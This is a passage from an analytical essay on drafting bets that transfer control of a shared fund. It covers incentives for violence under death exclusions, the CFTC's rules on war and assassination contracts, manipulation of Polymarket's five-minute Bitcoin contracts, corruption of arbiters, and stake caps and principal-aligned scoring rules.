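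Excluding death also fails to remove the incentive to kill. Suppose the rules of a bet on whether a leader will leave office count resignation but not death. If he has almost agreed to resign, a contract that pays $1 for "no" might sell for 10 cents. A buyer could then collect the full $1 by killing him before he resigns. The exclusion shifts the incentive from people who bet on his departure to people who bet against it.

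Refunding every stake has a similar flaw. A bettor who paid 60 cents for a contract that is now worth 10 would gain 50 cents if a death canceled it. Paying each side the last market price before the death removes most of this gain, although someone who knew of a plot could still profit if rumors moved the price.

Ana and Ben have no market price to use instead. If they agreed to split the fund evenly if a named official died, the death would raise the expected units of a trustee who was about to lose from 60 to 80. Canceling the bet this way would therefore halve the reward for a killing but not eliminate it.

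### The US rules on violence

The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* quotes the US statute, under which the CFTC "may" find that contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. The law firm Cahill notes that the agency's 2011 rule banned these categories without defining them or requiring that finding, and that nearly every attempt to apply the rule led to a dispute.

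In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC interpreted assassination, war and terrorism broadly. Assassination would include any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States, since killings inside the country already count as unlawful activity. A single missile strike would count as war, even without a declaration of war. Terrorism would include a politically motivated cyberattack that shut down a power grid.

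The CFTC also considered whether violence could bring about events that sound peaceful. It treated a contract on whether Maduro would be "out of office" by a certain date as involving assassination, because killing him would satisfy it. The contract would not fall into that category if its terms counted only electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, negotiated departure or natural death. A contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities were still working would likewise involve war unless its terms excluded military attack.

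Checking every way an event could happen is good practice when drafting a contract, but the CFTC's list does not make a contract safe. Under the revised wording, anyone who had bet on Maduro staying in office would win if he were assassinated. Counting natural death as leaving office also gives those who bet on him leaving a reason to make a killing look natural.

The proposal is less strict about contracts on measurements. A contract on the amount of oil passing through the Strait of Hormuz would not count as involving war, because commercial shipping determines the result. Nor would a contract on whether oil closes above $120 a barrel. This may be a sensible legal boundary, since violence affects many prices and businesses need to insure against the changes. But it is a poor guide to incentives, because someone who attacks tankers can still win a bet on low traffic. The CFTC allows violence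 to affect the oil contracts indirectly but objects to the enrichment contract unless its terms exclude attack, even though an attack could decide any of them.

The agency concluded that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war were "highly likely" to be against the public interest. It cited the reward for violence, the risk of leaks and the difficulty of establishing what has happened during a war. Its concern about driving traders to foreign markets matters little for a private contract, since Ana and Ben will not look for a foreign exchange if their drafter rejects an event.

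BTC-ECHO's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror?* reports that the agency's chair, Michael Selig, was the only sitting member of its five-seat commission when it adopted the final rule in December. Senator Adam Schiff promises to seek a vote in Congress to overturn the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, though the president could veto the result. A drafter who wants a lasting standard should therefore not rely on the current rule alone.

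### When to refuse the bet

A drafter should refuse a bet outright if any of these conditions holds:

- **Violence against an identifiable target could decide it.** The target may be a person, a small group or a particular place. The drafter should check both sides of the bet, including what happens if the contract is void.
- **A party is responsible for people whose deaths would help it win.** Ben could cause deaths by delaying a shipment of medicine, without attacking anyone.
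- **A party could gain by keeping quiet about a planned attack.** This applies even if the party has no influence over the attackers.
- **Excluding violence would leave little of the event.** The parties will then disagree about what they were really betting on, as Kalshi and its customers did.

The first condition excludes most bets on what a named person will do, including whether the fund's largest donor renews her gift, because her death would prevent the renewal. The earlier screen already rejects many such events because one person can settle them. The trustees lose little by refusing the rest, since they can choose among many other events. The Policy Analysis Market was a harder case because its sponsors wanted forecasts of those particular dangers. Two governments negotiating over a shared resource are more like Ana and Ben. They should not make control of it depend on whether war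 breaks out, because either can start one.

Large totals are the main exception. Hanson recommends forecasting them, and the CFTC is willing to allow contracts on crime rates across a wide area over long periods. The trustees can check whether a total is large enough. Suppose they bet on whether a country will have more than 10,000 malaria deaths next year, and their forecasts follow a normal distribution centered on that figure with a standard deviation of 500. One additional death then changes the probability by at most about 0.0008. If control is worth 40 lives to the party that wants the higher figure, its expected gain from that death is only 0.03 lives, so even an altruist who considered only the number of lives would have no reason to cause it.

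The result changes if the trustees bet on deaths in a few villages. With an expected 20 deaths and a standard deviation of 5, one death near the threshold changes the probability by about 0.08 and is worth 3.2 lives by the same calculation. The trustees should refuse that bet. The national bet is safer still if neither trustee runs the country's malaria program, because even a trustee who cared nothing for strangers would find the national total very hard to change. The trustee who bet on fewer deaths could try to win by preventing some, and the fund would have no reason to object.

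## Writing a settlement rule that is hard to bend

Neither trustee can do much about how many people die of malaria across a country, but their contract settles on a published count of those deaths. If Ana needs a low figure, she might persuade the official who compiles the register to hold back a late batch of death certificates, or argue that patients who also had pneumonia shouldn't count. So once a drafter has found an event that neither party can influence, they have to ask the five screening questions again about the measurement.

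### Moving a price for a few seconds

Economists have studied this problem most closely in contracts that settle on a market price. Many futures contracts end in a cash payment based on the price of the underlying asset instead of delivery of the asset. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that a trader with no special knowledge can profit by taking a position in such a contract, then trading the underlying asset just before settlement to move the price that determines her payment. She will usually lose money on the second trade because her own trading moves the price against her, so the scheme is profitable only when her gain on the contract exceeds that loss.

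Suppose Bitcoin is trading at $99,980 a few seconds before noon, and a trader holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin is at or above $100,000 at noon. Buying 20 bitcoins would lift the price steadily to $100,010, so she would pay an average of $15 above the starting price for each. If the price then falls back and she sells at $99,980, she loses 20 × $15 = $300 on the bitcoins but collects $10,000 on the contracts that she would otherwise have missed.

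If she held twice as many contracts, her gain would double but the push would cost the same, so the danger grows with the amount people bet. Kumar and Seppi also found that profits fall to zero as the number of manipulators grows, but this offers little protection in a contract with two parties.

Settling in goods instead of cash doesn't solve the problem. According to Pirrong (2001), in *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts*, it is always possible to design a delivery contract that is harder for a large buyer to corner than a given cash-settled one, but large sellers can then manipulate it more easily. The parties do share an interest in a better rule, because manipulation can leave every trader worse off, as Zhang (2019) found in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*.

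### The five-minute Bitcoin contracts

The study of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract by Dai and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence of this scheme in a betting market. They combined the public record of more than 60 million transactions in the contract with Binance trading data, and compared the last ten seconds of five-minute windows before and after the contract launched on February 12, 2026.

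The surge in late trading after the launch was concentrated in windows where it could change the result. With ten seconds left, bettors still put the odds near even in about 6% of windows. The late jump in Binance order flow was about 3.9 times as large in those windows as in the others. About a quarter of the final price movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

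Dai and colleagues divided the net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window by the typical ten-second flow earlier in the same window, to find windows in which somebody had probably pushed the price. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. In each, the final flow was at least 16 times the typical one. The measure uses neither the contract's price nor its result, so the labels don't depend on whether the push worked. The labeled windows fell disproportionately overnight and on weekends, when the same amount of money moves the price further. In near-even labeled windows, the slight underdog won 65% of the time when the push favored it, compared with 41% in normal windows.

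Dai and colleagues then looked for accounts that had traded in at least five labeled windows and made at least $2,000 in them. They found 821 such accounts among about 243,000. Over two months, these accounts gained $8.2 million in the labeled windows, while market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million. The 821 accounts roughly broke even in the other windows.

I would put less weight on these sums than on the order flow.

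Dai and colleagues chose accounts that had won in the labeled windows, so the group was bound to show a profit there. A group that was just lucky would also tend to break even elsewhere. The timing of the late trades and the price reversals don't depend on that choice.

The study also does not show who was trading on Binance. *Трейдеры «выкачивают» миллионы из Polymarket* (2026), a report in the Russian technology magazine Хакер, notes that the researchers could not prove intent or establish that the people placing the Binance orders also held the contracts. They did test the main innocent explanation, which is that a market maker who has sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to hedge his risk and move the price unintentionally. But once one side is over 90% likely to win, small changes in Bitcoin's price barely affect the contract, so he has almost nothing to hedge. In those windows,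 a push against the favorite overturned the result a third of the time. A hedger would also buy gradually as his exposure grew, but net buying on Binance was close to zero 215 seconds into the window, and about $1.7 million then arrived in the last ten seconds.

One of the two remedies Dai and colleagues propose is a longer contract, which gives other traders time to move the price well away from its starting point, so a small push seldom decides the result. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same price source, yet late order flow rose by only about 7% when it settled, with no detectable reversal.

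The other remedy is to use an average price for settlement. Polymarket announced this change on July 30, 2026, two weeks after Bloomberg reported the study. The five-minute contract used a 30-second average from August 7 and a 60-second average from August 14. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as far, so the trader in the example would have to lift Bitcoin by $180 instead of $30. If each extra dollar takes the same amount of buying, she needs six times as many bitcoins at six times the average markup, and her loss rises 36-fold to $10,800. That exceeds the $10,000 she stands to win, though she would still profit with 20,000 contracts.

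Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the 60-second average. Pushes against a favorite with at least a 90% chance of winning succeeded 27% of the time before the change. Afterward they succeeded 2.5% of the time, close to the 2% of normal windows that such favorites lost anyway. Some of that drop is automatic, because an average dilutes any late movement, including one caused by real news. Stronger evidence comes from the late surge, which was over three times as large in near-even windows as in others before the change but no larger afterward. The researchers found little sign that manipulators were spreading their trades over the whole minute.

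### Rulings made by people

Most events that would interest the trustees have no market price, so somebody has to read the evidence and decide what happened. Bettors can pressure that person, who may not know about the bet.

On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors then tried to get him to change the report. They had wagered more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, even if they landed and did damage, so people who had bet "no" needed the object to be debris from an interception. Some politely asked Fabian for a correction, and somebody circulated a forged email in which he agreed to make one. A bettor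 offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade him. Then a man who said the report would cost his side $900,000 sent threats that mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings. Washington Post reporters reviewed one of the messages for a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian went to the police and left his report unchanged, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

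Fabian had never agreed to settle a bet. The contract depended on a distinction that few people could check, so bettors targeted a man who had written about it. A drafter should choose facts that many people can verify and ask a source's permission before relying on it.

Voting spreads the decision among more people. Polymarket settles many contracts through UMA, where somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. The proposal stands if nobody challenges it in time. If somebody does, the dispute can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's digital token. Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a vote takes two to four days, and UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt it would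 cost more than any possible profit.

A vote can still produce the wrong ruling. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract from March 2025, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, but the contract settled as "yes" after a challenge. UMA's voters have a reason to side with the majority even when they think it is wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, reports that five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and thirteen controlled over 65%, enough to pass a ruling. Smaller voters may be afraid to oppose a large holder who has visibly taken a side.

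Liu and colleagues propose that the voters needed to swing a ruling should stand to lose at least as much as anyone could gain from a false one. If swinging it takes half the votes and a false ruling is worth $1 million, all the voters together must stake at least $2 million. A second panel could later confiscate the stakes of those who voted falsely and compensate the victims, although the ruling would stand. This assumes that the second panel is reliable and that the question has a correct answer. By the same principle, Ana and Ben would need an arbiter with more to lose than either trustee could offer. Few individuals would qualify if the fund were large.

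### Paying arbiters to report honestly

*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a vote that can work even if some arbiters secretly hold bets. The contract pays out in proportion to the votes, so if four of five arbiters say the event happened, a $1 contract pays 80 cents. Each of the five can move the payout by only 20 cents, whereas under majority rule a single arbiter can sometimes flip the entire payout.

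The mechanism also pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if their reports match. An arbiter who saw evidence for "yes" believes with probability μ₁ that the other did too, and one who saw evidence for "no" believes with probability μ₀ that the other saw evidence for "yes." Let c be the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₀. Matching reports of "yes" earn k(1 − c) and matching reports of "no" earn kc, where k sets the scale of the payments. The answer that arbiters expect to be common earns less, so an arbiter with surprising evidence still has a reason to report it.

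Suppose there are m arbiters and one holds n contracts. Lying gains that arbiter n/m on the contracts and costs k(μ₁ − μ₀)/2 in expected pay. If the others are honest, honesty is the best policy when

k ≥ 2n / [m(μ₁ − μ₀)].

The difference μ₁ − μ₀ measures how clear the question is. It is close to 1 for a question like who won a basketball championship, and lower for one like whether a candidate told a lie in a debate. For an arbiter with 100 contracts on a panel of five, k must be at least $44 if the difference is 0.9 and $133 if it is 0.3, so vague wording triples the amount needed to keep the arbiter honest. Enlarging the panel doesn't reduce the total cost, because each arbiter has less influence but also receives less pay.

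Freeman and colleagues calculate that a trading fee of about 5% could cover the payments in realistic markets, such as one where the question is clear and no arbiter accounts for more than 2% of the trading. They acknowledge that honesty is not the only stable outcome. The arbiters might earn more by all giving the same answer without looking at the evidence.

The trustees have no crowd of traders to charge for the arbiters' pay. Suppose an arbiter cared about Ana's victory as much as she does, so that n is worth 40 units. Even with a clear question, the trustees would have to pay the panel 40 units to keep it honest, while the bet gains Ana only 12 units over an even split and Ben only 8. They should look for arbiters with no stake in the outcome instead of trying to outbid an arbiter's stake. They can still use the proportional payout, giving Ana 80% of the fund if four of five arbiters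 find for her. Each arbiter then controls 8 units instead of a possible 40, but the trustees may end up splitting a fund that they had meant to give to either Ana or Ben.

### What each safeguard costs

The trustees could base settlement on average unemployment from October to December instead of the December figure, so that an error in one month counts for only a third as much. The average would be somewhat less relevant, since a real jump in December would also count for only a third as much. Averaging also wouldn't protect against someone who can distort every month's figure.

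Using several independent evaluators can make a settlement harder to corrupt. Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of corrupting any one evaluator. If the contract requires two out of three to confirm the event, and her chances with each are independent, she succeeds about 2.8% of the time. Requiring all three would cut that to 0.1%, but Ben could then block confirmation by corrupting any one of them. With the same 10% chance for each, he would succeed about 27% of the time.

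Independent measurements are hard to get. Polymarket's Bitcoin price combined many exchanges, using averages weighted by trading volume and then two rounds of medians. But traders who profit from price gaps kept prices on the exchanges so close together that moving the price on the largest one could still move the combined price past the settlement threshold. Three evaluators who all use the same health ministry's spreadsheet would give the trustees similarly little protection. Independent measurements cost more, and they will sometimes disagree even when nobody has manipulated them.

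**The rule should name arbiters who have no stake in the outcome.** People who know the field well enough to judge a pilot often know one of the trustees. Outsiders have less reason to favor anyone, but also less reason to study the evidence, so the trustees should pay the arbiters and require written reasons for their decisions. The trustees should also name replacements in advance. Otherwise, the party that expects to lose can gain by pressuring an arbiter to resign.

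**A contract should set its rules for ambiguity in advance.** Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications of Polymarket contracts. In most of the cases he could match to a request for a ruling, the clarification came after the request existed but before anyone had proposed an outcome. By then people have usually placed bets, so any clarification helps one side. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early. A fixed date for the ruling would prevent most of these. The unemployment contract should also state whether it uses the first published figure or a later revision.

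The contract also needs a default for cases that remain unclear. An even split would reward a losing trustee for confusing matters, because it would raise that trustee's valuation of the result from 60 units to 80, as in a bet canceled by a death. Any other division between the trustees has the same problem, since their two valuations always add up to 160 and at least one of them gets 80 or more. The default has to be something both like no better than losing, such as giving the fund to an outside charity that each values at 60 units. If honest confusion has a 5% chance of arising, each trustee expects 1 unit less under this default than under an even split. That seems a reasonable sacrifice when the evidence is easy to muddy.

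### When the winner gains power over the arbiter

Unlike the winner of a cash bet, who may never deal with the arbiter again, the winner of a control contract runs an institution that may be able to hire the arbiter, fund her research or end her career. Even if Ana offers no bribe, the arbiter can see that Ana, if she won, could use the fund to reward a favorable ruling, while Ben would have little left to retaliate with. Besides checking the arbiter's present interests, the trustees should therefore pay her full fee into an outside account before the event and agree that the fund will neither employ nor finance her for some years afterward.

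The danger is greater when the trustees bet repeatedly. If Ana wins the first year and takes over the budget, she may also take over the staff who collect the second year's data. An early winner could then keep winning without making better predictions. The money and staff for every later measurement should be outside both trustees' control from the start. The problem is harder when two governments bet on a statistic that one of them publishes, because that government controls the measurement before anyone has won.

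Ana and Ben should also finish any appeal before the handover and share control of the fund equally until then. Under Liu and colleagues' design, winners collect their money first and the review comes later. That is tolerable for money, because a confiscated stake can compensate the losers. But a trustee who has run the fund for a year has already spent money and replaced staff, and may have gained influence over the reviewers. If the winner is to run the fund for ten years and an appeal takes up the first six months, Ana and Ben each lose 5% of their expected gain from the bet, or 0.6 units for Ana and 0.4 for Ben.

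## Limiting stakes and changing payments so that steering does not pay

Sometimes the best available event is one the parties can influence. A company that wants to know whether its software will ship on time has to ask the people writing it, and Ana and Ben may have no unrelated disagreement strong enough to bet on. In these cases, the drafter can keep the event and change what each party stands to gain from it, by reducing the stake or adding a payment that offsets it.

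### Limits on each person's position

In his chapter of *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006), Hanson suggests limiting bettors' stakes. In his example, a company opens a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. Each employee on the project already has a *natural stake*, meaning what he would gain or lose from the event if he had placed no bets. If finishing on time is worth at least $200 to an employee in professional reputation, and the company thinks a benefit of $100 is enough to stop him from harming the project, he can safely bet against it until his bets would pay him $100 if it is late.

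For example, he could pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project misses its deadline. If the project is on time, he gains $200 in reputation and loses the $50, which leaves him $150 ahead. If it is late, he is $50 ahead, so he is still $100 better off when the project succeeds. That difference would be the same if he had paid $20 or $90 for the contract, because he pays the price either way. The company should therefore limit how much his bets can pay out rather than how much he spends on them.

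The limit applies only to bets against the project. An employee who bets on success has more reason to help, so Hanson would let him bet as much as he likes.

Some employees' reputations don't depend on meeting the deadline, so any bet against the project would give them a reason to want it to fail. Hanson thinks it unwise to leave people so close to wanting failure. He would give them a bonus for finishing on time and let them trade it away if they expect a delay. An employee who sells the whole bonus again has no stake in either outcome, so the bonus mainly gives doubters something to bet with.

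The scheme works only if the company can estimate employees' natural stakes and find hidden accounts and shared interests. Some stakes, such as reputation, are hard to value in dollars. If finishing on time is worth only $80 to the employee, the same position leaves him $20 better off when the project is late. Someone who dislikes the project's leader may have wanted the project to fail from the start. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with a similar problem, in which experts care about the decision that a manager will base on their forecasts. It proposes a payment that offsets the expert's interest, which also requires the manager to know that interest.

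Hidden positions are at least as serious a problem, because an employee can trade through a friend's account or have his wife place the bet. Hanson says that advisers who also trade should disclose any strong interests they share with other people who hold positions, but he admits that secret accounts and complicated shared interests could defeat this. He also recommends anonymous trading, so that staff can contradict a project leader's optimistic forecast without fear of punishment. A company that wants both anonymity and position limits needs somebody who can see every account and does not answer to the project leader. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, recommends making sure that investigators can subpoena trading records, though that helps only once somebody suspects a crime.

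Limits can also deprive the company of information. It most needs to hear from an employee who is certain that the project will be late, but he has to stop betting at $100. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, raise this objection to limits on trading and look for cases that don't need them. In their model, two employees decide each week whether to work hard on a project, and they also trade on whether it will succeed. If they gain or lose something by working hard, apart from what they make in the market, and the amount is within a certain range, they work exactly as they would have without the market and forecast honestly. They still loaf if they lose more than they gain by working hard, as they would without a market. But when they neither gain nor lose by working hard, the market can distort both their work and their forecasts. The model supports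 Hanson's idea that natural stakes offer some protection, although its employees are rather trusting, since each treats the other's latest forecast as sincere.

### Insurable interest

The same idea appeared much earlier in insurance law. In eighteenth-century Britain, people insured strangers' lives to gamble on when they would die. The preamble to the *Life Assurance Act 1774* describes this as "a mischievous kind of gaming." Under the Act, a policy on a life or other event is void if the person who benefits has no interest in that life or event. The policy must name the people who benefit, and nobody can recover more than the value of their interest. Insurance on ships and goods is exempt.

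These rules closely match Hanson's scheme. The first requires a natural stake, the second makes it harder to hide who holds the position, and the third caps the payout. Hanson compares insurable interest to limiting who may trade, and Macey and Enriques use it to argue for excluding whole classes of contract. The cap on recovery suggests a milder rule that would let people with a small interest place a small bet.

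The Act's cap is looser than Hanson's. Under the Act, an employee with a $200 interest in finishing on time could insure the full $200, and would then not care whether the project was late. Hanson's cap limits him to $100, so he still wants the project to succeed. Insurers leave part of a loss uncovered for the same reason. The homeowner whose policy paid 80% of any fire damage had too little reason to replace her wiring, but she still did not want a fire.

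A strict requirement of insurable interest would rule out most control contracts. Ana would have to lose something when the settling event happened, and winning control could do no more than make up for that loss. If the trustees bet on a neutral event, neither of them loses anything from it. They can still cap the stake, but the cap has to depend on how much effort or money it would take them to interfere.

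### Capping the trustees' bet

Suppose either trustee can shift the event's probability by 0.1, but doing so does 1 unit of harm to the shared goal. With the whole fund at stake, the shift is worth 4 units to a trustee, so both will steer. If they instead stake only a share s of the fund on the event and split the rest evenly, winning is worth 40s units more than losing, and the shift is worth 4s. When s is less than a quarter, this is less than the 1 unit of harm, so neither trustee gains by steering.

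With a quarter at stake, Ana directs 62.5% of the fund if the event happens and 37.5% if it does not. She expects 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 75 = 83 units, and Ben expects 82. At exactly a quarter they are indifferent about steering, so the actual stake should be a little lower. Their gains over an even split have shrunk from 12 and 8 units to about 3 and 2.

On these numbers, Ana and Ben would both be much better off leaving the whole fund at stake and tolerating the steering. If both steered, their pushes would cancel out and waste 2 units, but Ana would still expect 90 units and Ben 86.

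The cap looks better when interference does more damage. In the earlier example, the same push cost 3 units, and steering left Ana with 86 and Ben with 82. If a cap instead limits their stakes to three quarters of the fund, the most they can bet before steering pays, Ana expects 89 and Ben 86. Both trustees prefer the cap if a push of this size costs between 2.4 and 4 units. Above 4, they do not need one. A drafter should therefore work out how much steering would waste before imposing a cap that prevents it.

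These examples allow only one size of push. In practice, a trustee can usually interfere a little at almost no cost, but each further step costs more. Suppose the cost rises with the square of the push, and a push of 0.1 still costs 1 unit. Each trustee will then push by 0.2s, so any stake produces some steering. The table shows each trustee's expected gain over an even split once both have steered.

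| Share of the fund at stake | Size of each push | Units wasted in all | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Ben would choose to stake half the fund and Ana three quarters, so they could bargain over the figure. Ben does better at either figure than with no cap, because staking the whole fund leaves him no gain. Ana does better at three quarters than with no cap, and no worse at half. The best cap here still allows a moderate amount of steering.

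The right cap also depends on the event. To stop a push altogether, the share at stake must be less than

cost of the push ÷ (shift in probability × value of turning a loss into a win).

Ana could raise by 0.3 the chance that the fund's largest donor renews her gift, at a cost of 0.5 units. Dividing 0.5 by 0.3 × 40 gives a cap of about 4% of the fund. At that cap the trustees would gain only roughly half a unit and a third of a unit, so capping the stake cannot make it worthwhile to bet on an event this easy to influence.

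The single pilot that tested Ana's method works much better. Its result would partly persuade the loser, so turning a loss into a win is worth only 12 units to Ana and 21 to Ben. If shifting its chances by 0.1 costs 1 unit, Ana would not steer with a stake of up to 83%, and Ben would not with a stake of up to 47%. Hanson can set a different limit for each class of employee, but whatever Ana wins comes from Ben, so the lower limit has to apply to both. Even so, Ana gains about 8 units and Ben about 6 over an even split, compared with 3 and 2 from a neutral event that is just as easy to influence.

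This assumes that control can be divided like money. If the fund makes decisions by majority vote, 62.5% of the votes gives Ana full control, and the cap has no effect. The trustees could instead use a lottery in which the event decides who runs the whole fund with probability one quarter, and a fair coin decides otherwise. The bettors' expectations are again 83 and 82, and pushing the event is worth a quarter of what it was. The trustees must hold the lottery after the event is over, because if Ana learned beforehand that the event would count, she would again have the full 40 units at stake.

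A cap in the contract also limits only what the contract itself pays. Ana's deputy may expect a promotion if she wins, and Ben's brother may have bet money on the same event. The 1774 rule about naming everyone who benefits is worth copying, because the trustees cannot calculate a safe share without knowing who else has something to gain.

### Payments that never reward harm

A sponsor can change the payment formula, rather than limit how much a forecaster can win, so that the forecaster never gains from the outcome the sponsor fears. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls such a mechanism *principal-aligned*. The principal is whoever pays for the forecast and cares about the outcome. One of the paper's examples is a company whose market on a product release might reward employees for sabotaging the release.

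Ordinary scoring rules give even honest forecasters a stake in the outcome. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) describes the quadratic rule, under which someone who reports a probability r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. An engineer who honestly gives an on-time release a probability of 0.3 will receive 0.51 if the product is on time and 0.91 if it is late, so once he has made his forecast, he benefits from a delay.

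The company can fix this by adding a bonus of 1 for an on-time release. The engineer then receives 1.51 if the product is on time and still 0.91 if it is late. The bonus does not depend on his forecast, so his best report is still 0.3. If he forecasts r, he now earns 2r more from an on-time release than from a late one, and since r cannot be negative, no forecast gives him a reason to cause a delay. He also cannot profit by planning sabotage and then predicting it accurately. If the true probability is p and he reports it, his expected payment is 1 + p², which falls as he makes an on-time release less likely.

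With two possible outcomes, then, a proper scoring rule is safe if it pays at least as much for the outcome the principal prefers, whatever the forecast. Shi and colleagues characterize all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules for a discrete set of outcomes. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, work out the conditions for a completion time, and note that a generalization of that earlier result would also yield them. Let x be the time a task takes and y the forecast. A rule that rewards an honest forecast of the average must have the form

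S = f(x) + G(y) + (x − y) · G′(y),

where G is a convex function and G′ is its slope. This part of the result comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. The term f(x) does not depend on the forecast, so the company can choose it freely, as with the engineer's bonus. Delay never pays if

f′(x) + G′(y) ≤ 0

for every possible time and forecast. In other words, f must fall fast enough as the task drags on to outweigh anything the worker could gain by making a late forecast come true.

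For a task that lasts at most ten days, with G(y) = y² and f(x) = 200 − 20x, the score is 200 − 20x + 2xy − y². A worker who forecasts six days (y = 6) receives 164 − 8x points, which is 132 if he finishes in four days and 116 if he takes six. If the company had instead given him 100 points minus the square of his error, he would have received 96 for finishing in four days and 100 for six, so he would have done better to finish in four and hold the finished work back for two.

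Bacon and colleagues also want their rule to work when people can collude. In their model, a worker tells a manager what he knows about a task, the manager makes the forecast, and the worker then does the task. If the company paid the manager for accuracy and the worker for finishing well ahead of the forecast, the worker would hide any good news that might shorten the forecast. The two could also agree on a comfortable date, and the worker would slow down to meet it exactly. To prevent this, the company has to pay both of them under rules of the form above, and neither the worker's pay nor their combined pay may rise with delay. Then they have nothing to gain by conspiring, unlike the two voters in Chakraborty and Das's game, who split a profit at the sponsor's expense.

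The guarantee depends on Bacon and colleagues' assumption that the worker is content to work at full speed if nothing rewards him for slowing down. Their rule removes the incentive to slow down that paying for forecasts would otherwise create, but it may not outweigh a dislike of hard work or an outside bet on delay. In the ten-day example, a worker who has forecast ten days loses nothing by dawdling.

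### What it costs to align everyone

These bonuses are affordable for one engineer but become expensive when many people forecast the same event. In a market like Chakraborty and Das's, each forecaster receives his own score minus the previous forecast's score, so the scores in the middle cancel out and the sponsor pays only the last forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. Say the market opens at 0.5, the first forecaster raises it to 0.9, everyone else leaves it there, and the event happens. Under the quadratic rule, the sponsor pays 0.24 in total, whether there are ten forecasters or a hundred.

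This market is not principal-aligned. A forecaster who lowered the forecast from 0.9 to 0.3 would lose 0.48 if the event happened and gain 0.72 if it did not, which gives him a motive for sabotage. The sponsor can remove that motive by promising each forecaster a bonus of twice the forecast he inherited, payable if the event happens. This forecaster's bonus would be 1.8, so he would receive a net 1.32 if the event happened and 0.72 if it did not. The bonus depends on the previous forecast and not on his own, so he still has an incentive to report honestly.

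But the sponsor does not know in advance who will be a pessimist, so it has to promise the bonus to everyone. In the market that settled at 0.9, it now pays about 17 units in total if there are ten forecasters and about 179 if there are a hundred.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payment formula can avoid this growth in the worst case. With n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in that case cost the principal on the order of n times as much as one that is not aligned. The example suggests that this is because any of the forecasters might be able to do harm, so each needs a reason to want success, and paying one does nothing to restrain the others.

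Scaling down every payment would save money but give forecasters less incentive to find anything out. Shi and colleagues' erratum (2009) gives a way to measure that incentive. A rule provides incentive c if a forecaster who always gives the same report, whatever he believes, can lose at least c in expected payment. The quadratic rule provides an incentive of 0.25, because a forecaster who always reports 0.5 earns 0.25 less than one who is correctly certain of the answer. Halving the payments would halve the incentive.

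The sponsor might instead try to recover the bonuses through an entry fee. At a forecast of 0.9, the bonus of 1.8 is worth 1.62 on average, so the sponsor could charge that. A forecaster who thinks the true probability is 0.3 would expect only 0.54 from the bonus and 0.36 from correcting the forecast. After paying the fee, he would expect to lose 0.72, so he would stay away. The fee would prevent sabotage by excluding everyone who thought the project was in trouble.

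Position limits are probably better for a company with a large staff, even though they keep employees from revealing some of what they know. Bonuses make more sense for one worker or a small team whose effort matters a lot.

### Two equals without a principal

A scoring rule can be aligned with a principal only if there is one. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) describes the principal in these models as someone who has preferences about the state of the world but only observes it and makes payments. Nobody in the trustees' contract fits that description, because Ana and Ben both act on the world, and any control one wins is given up by the other.

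The obvious candidates are the fund's beneficiaries, since both trustees want to serve them. But if the beneficiaries don't care whether the settling event happens, an aligned contract cannot reward either trustee for causing or preventing it. Ana would have to receive the same share whether or not the event happens, so the contract would not be a bet.

The trustees can stake more if the event itself matters to the beneficiaries. Suppose they bet on whether the fund will open a clinic by June, and agree that opening on time would do 10 units of good. Ana bets that it will and Ben bets that it won't, with a share s of the fund at stake. If the clinic opens on time, Ana is 10 + 40s units better off by her own reckoning, and Ben is 10 − 40s better off by his. As long as s is no more than a quarter, Ben has no reason to delay the clinic, even if delaying it would take no money or effort. His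 position is like that of Hanson's employee, with the shared goal in place of reputation. The trustees should stake somewhat less than a quarter to leave a margin of safety like Hanson's $100.

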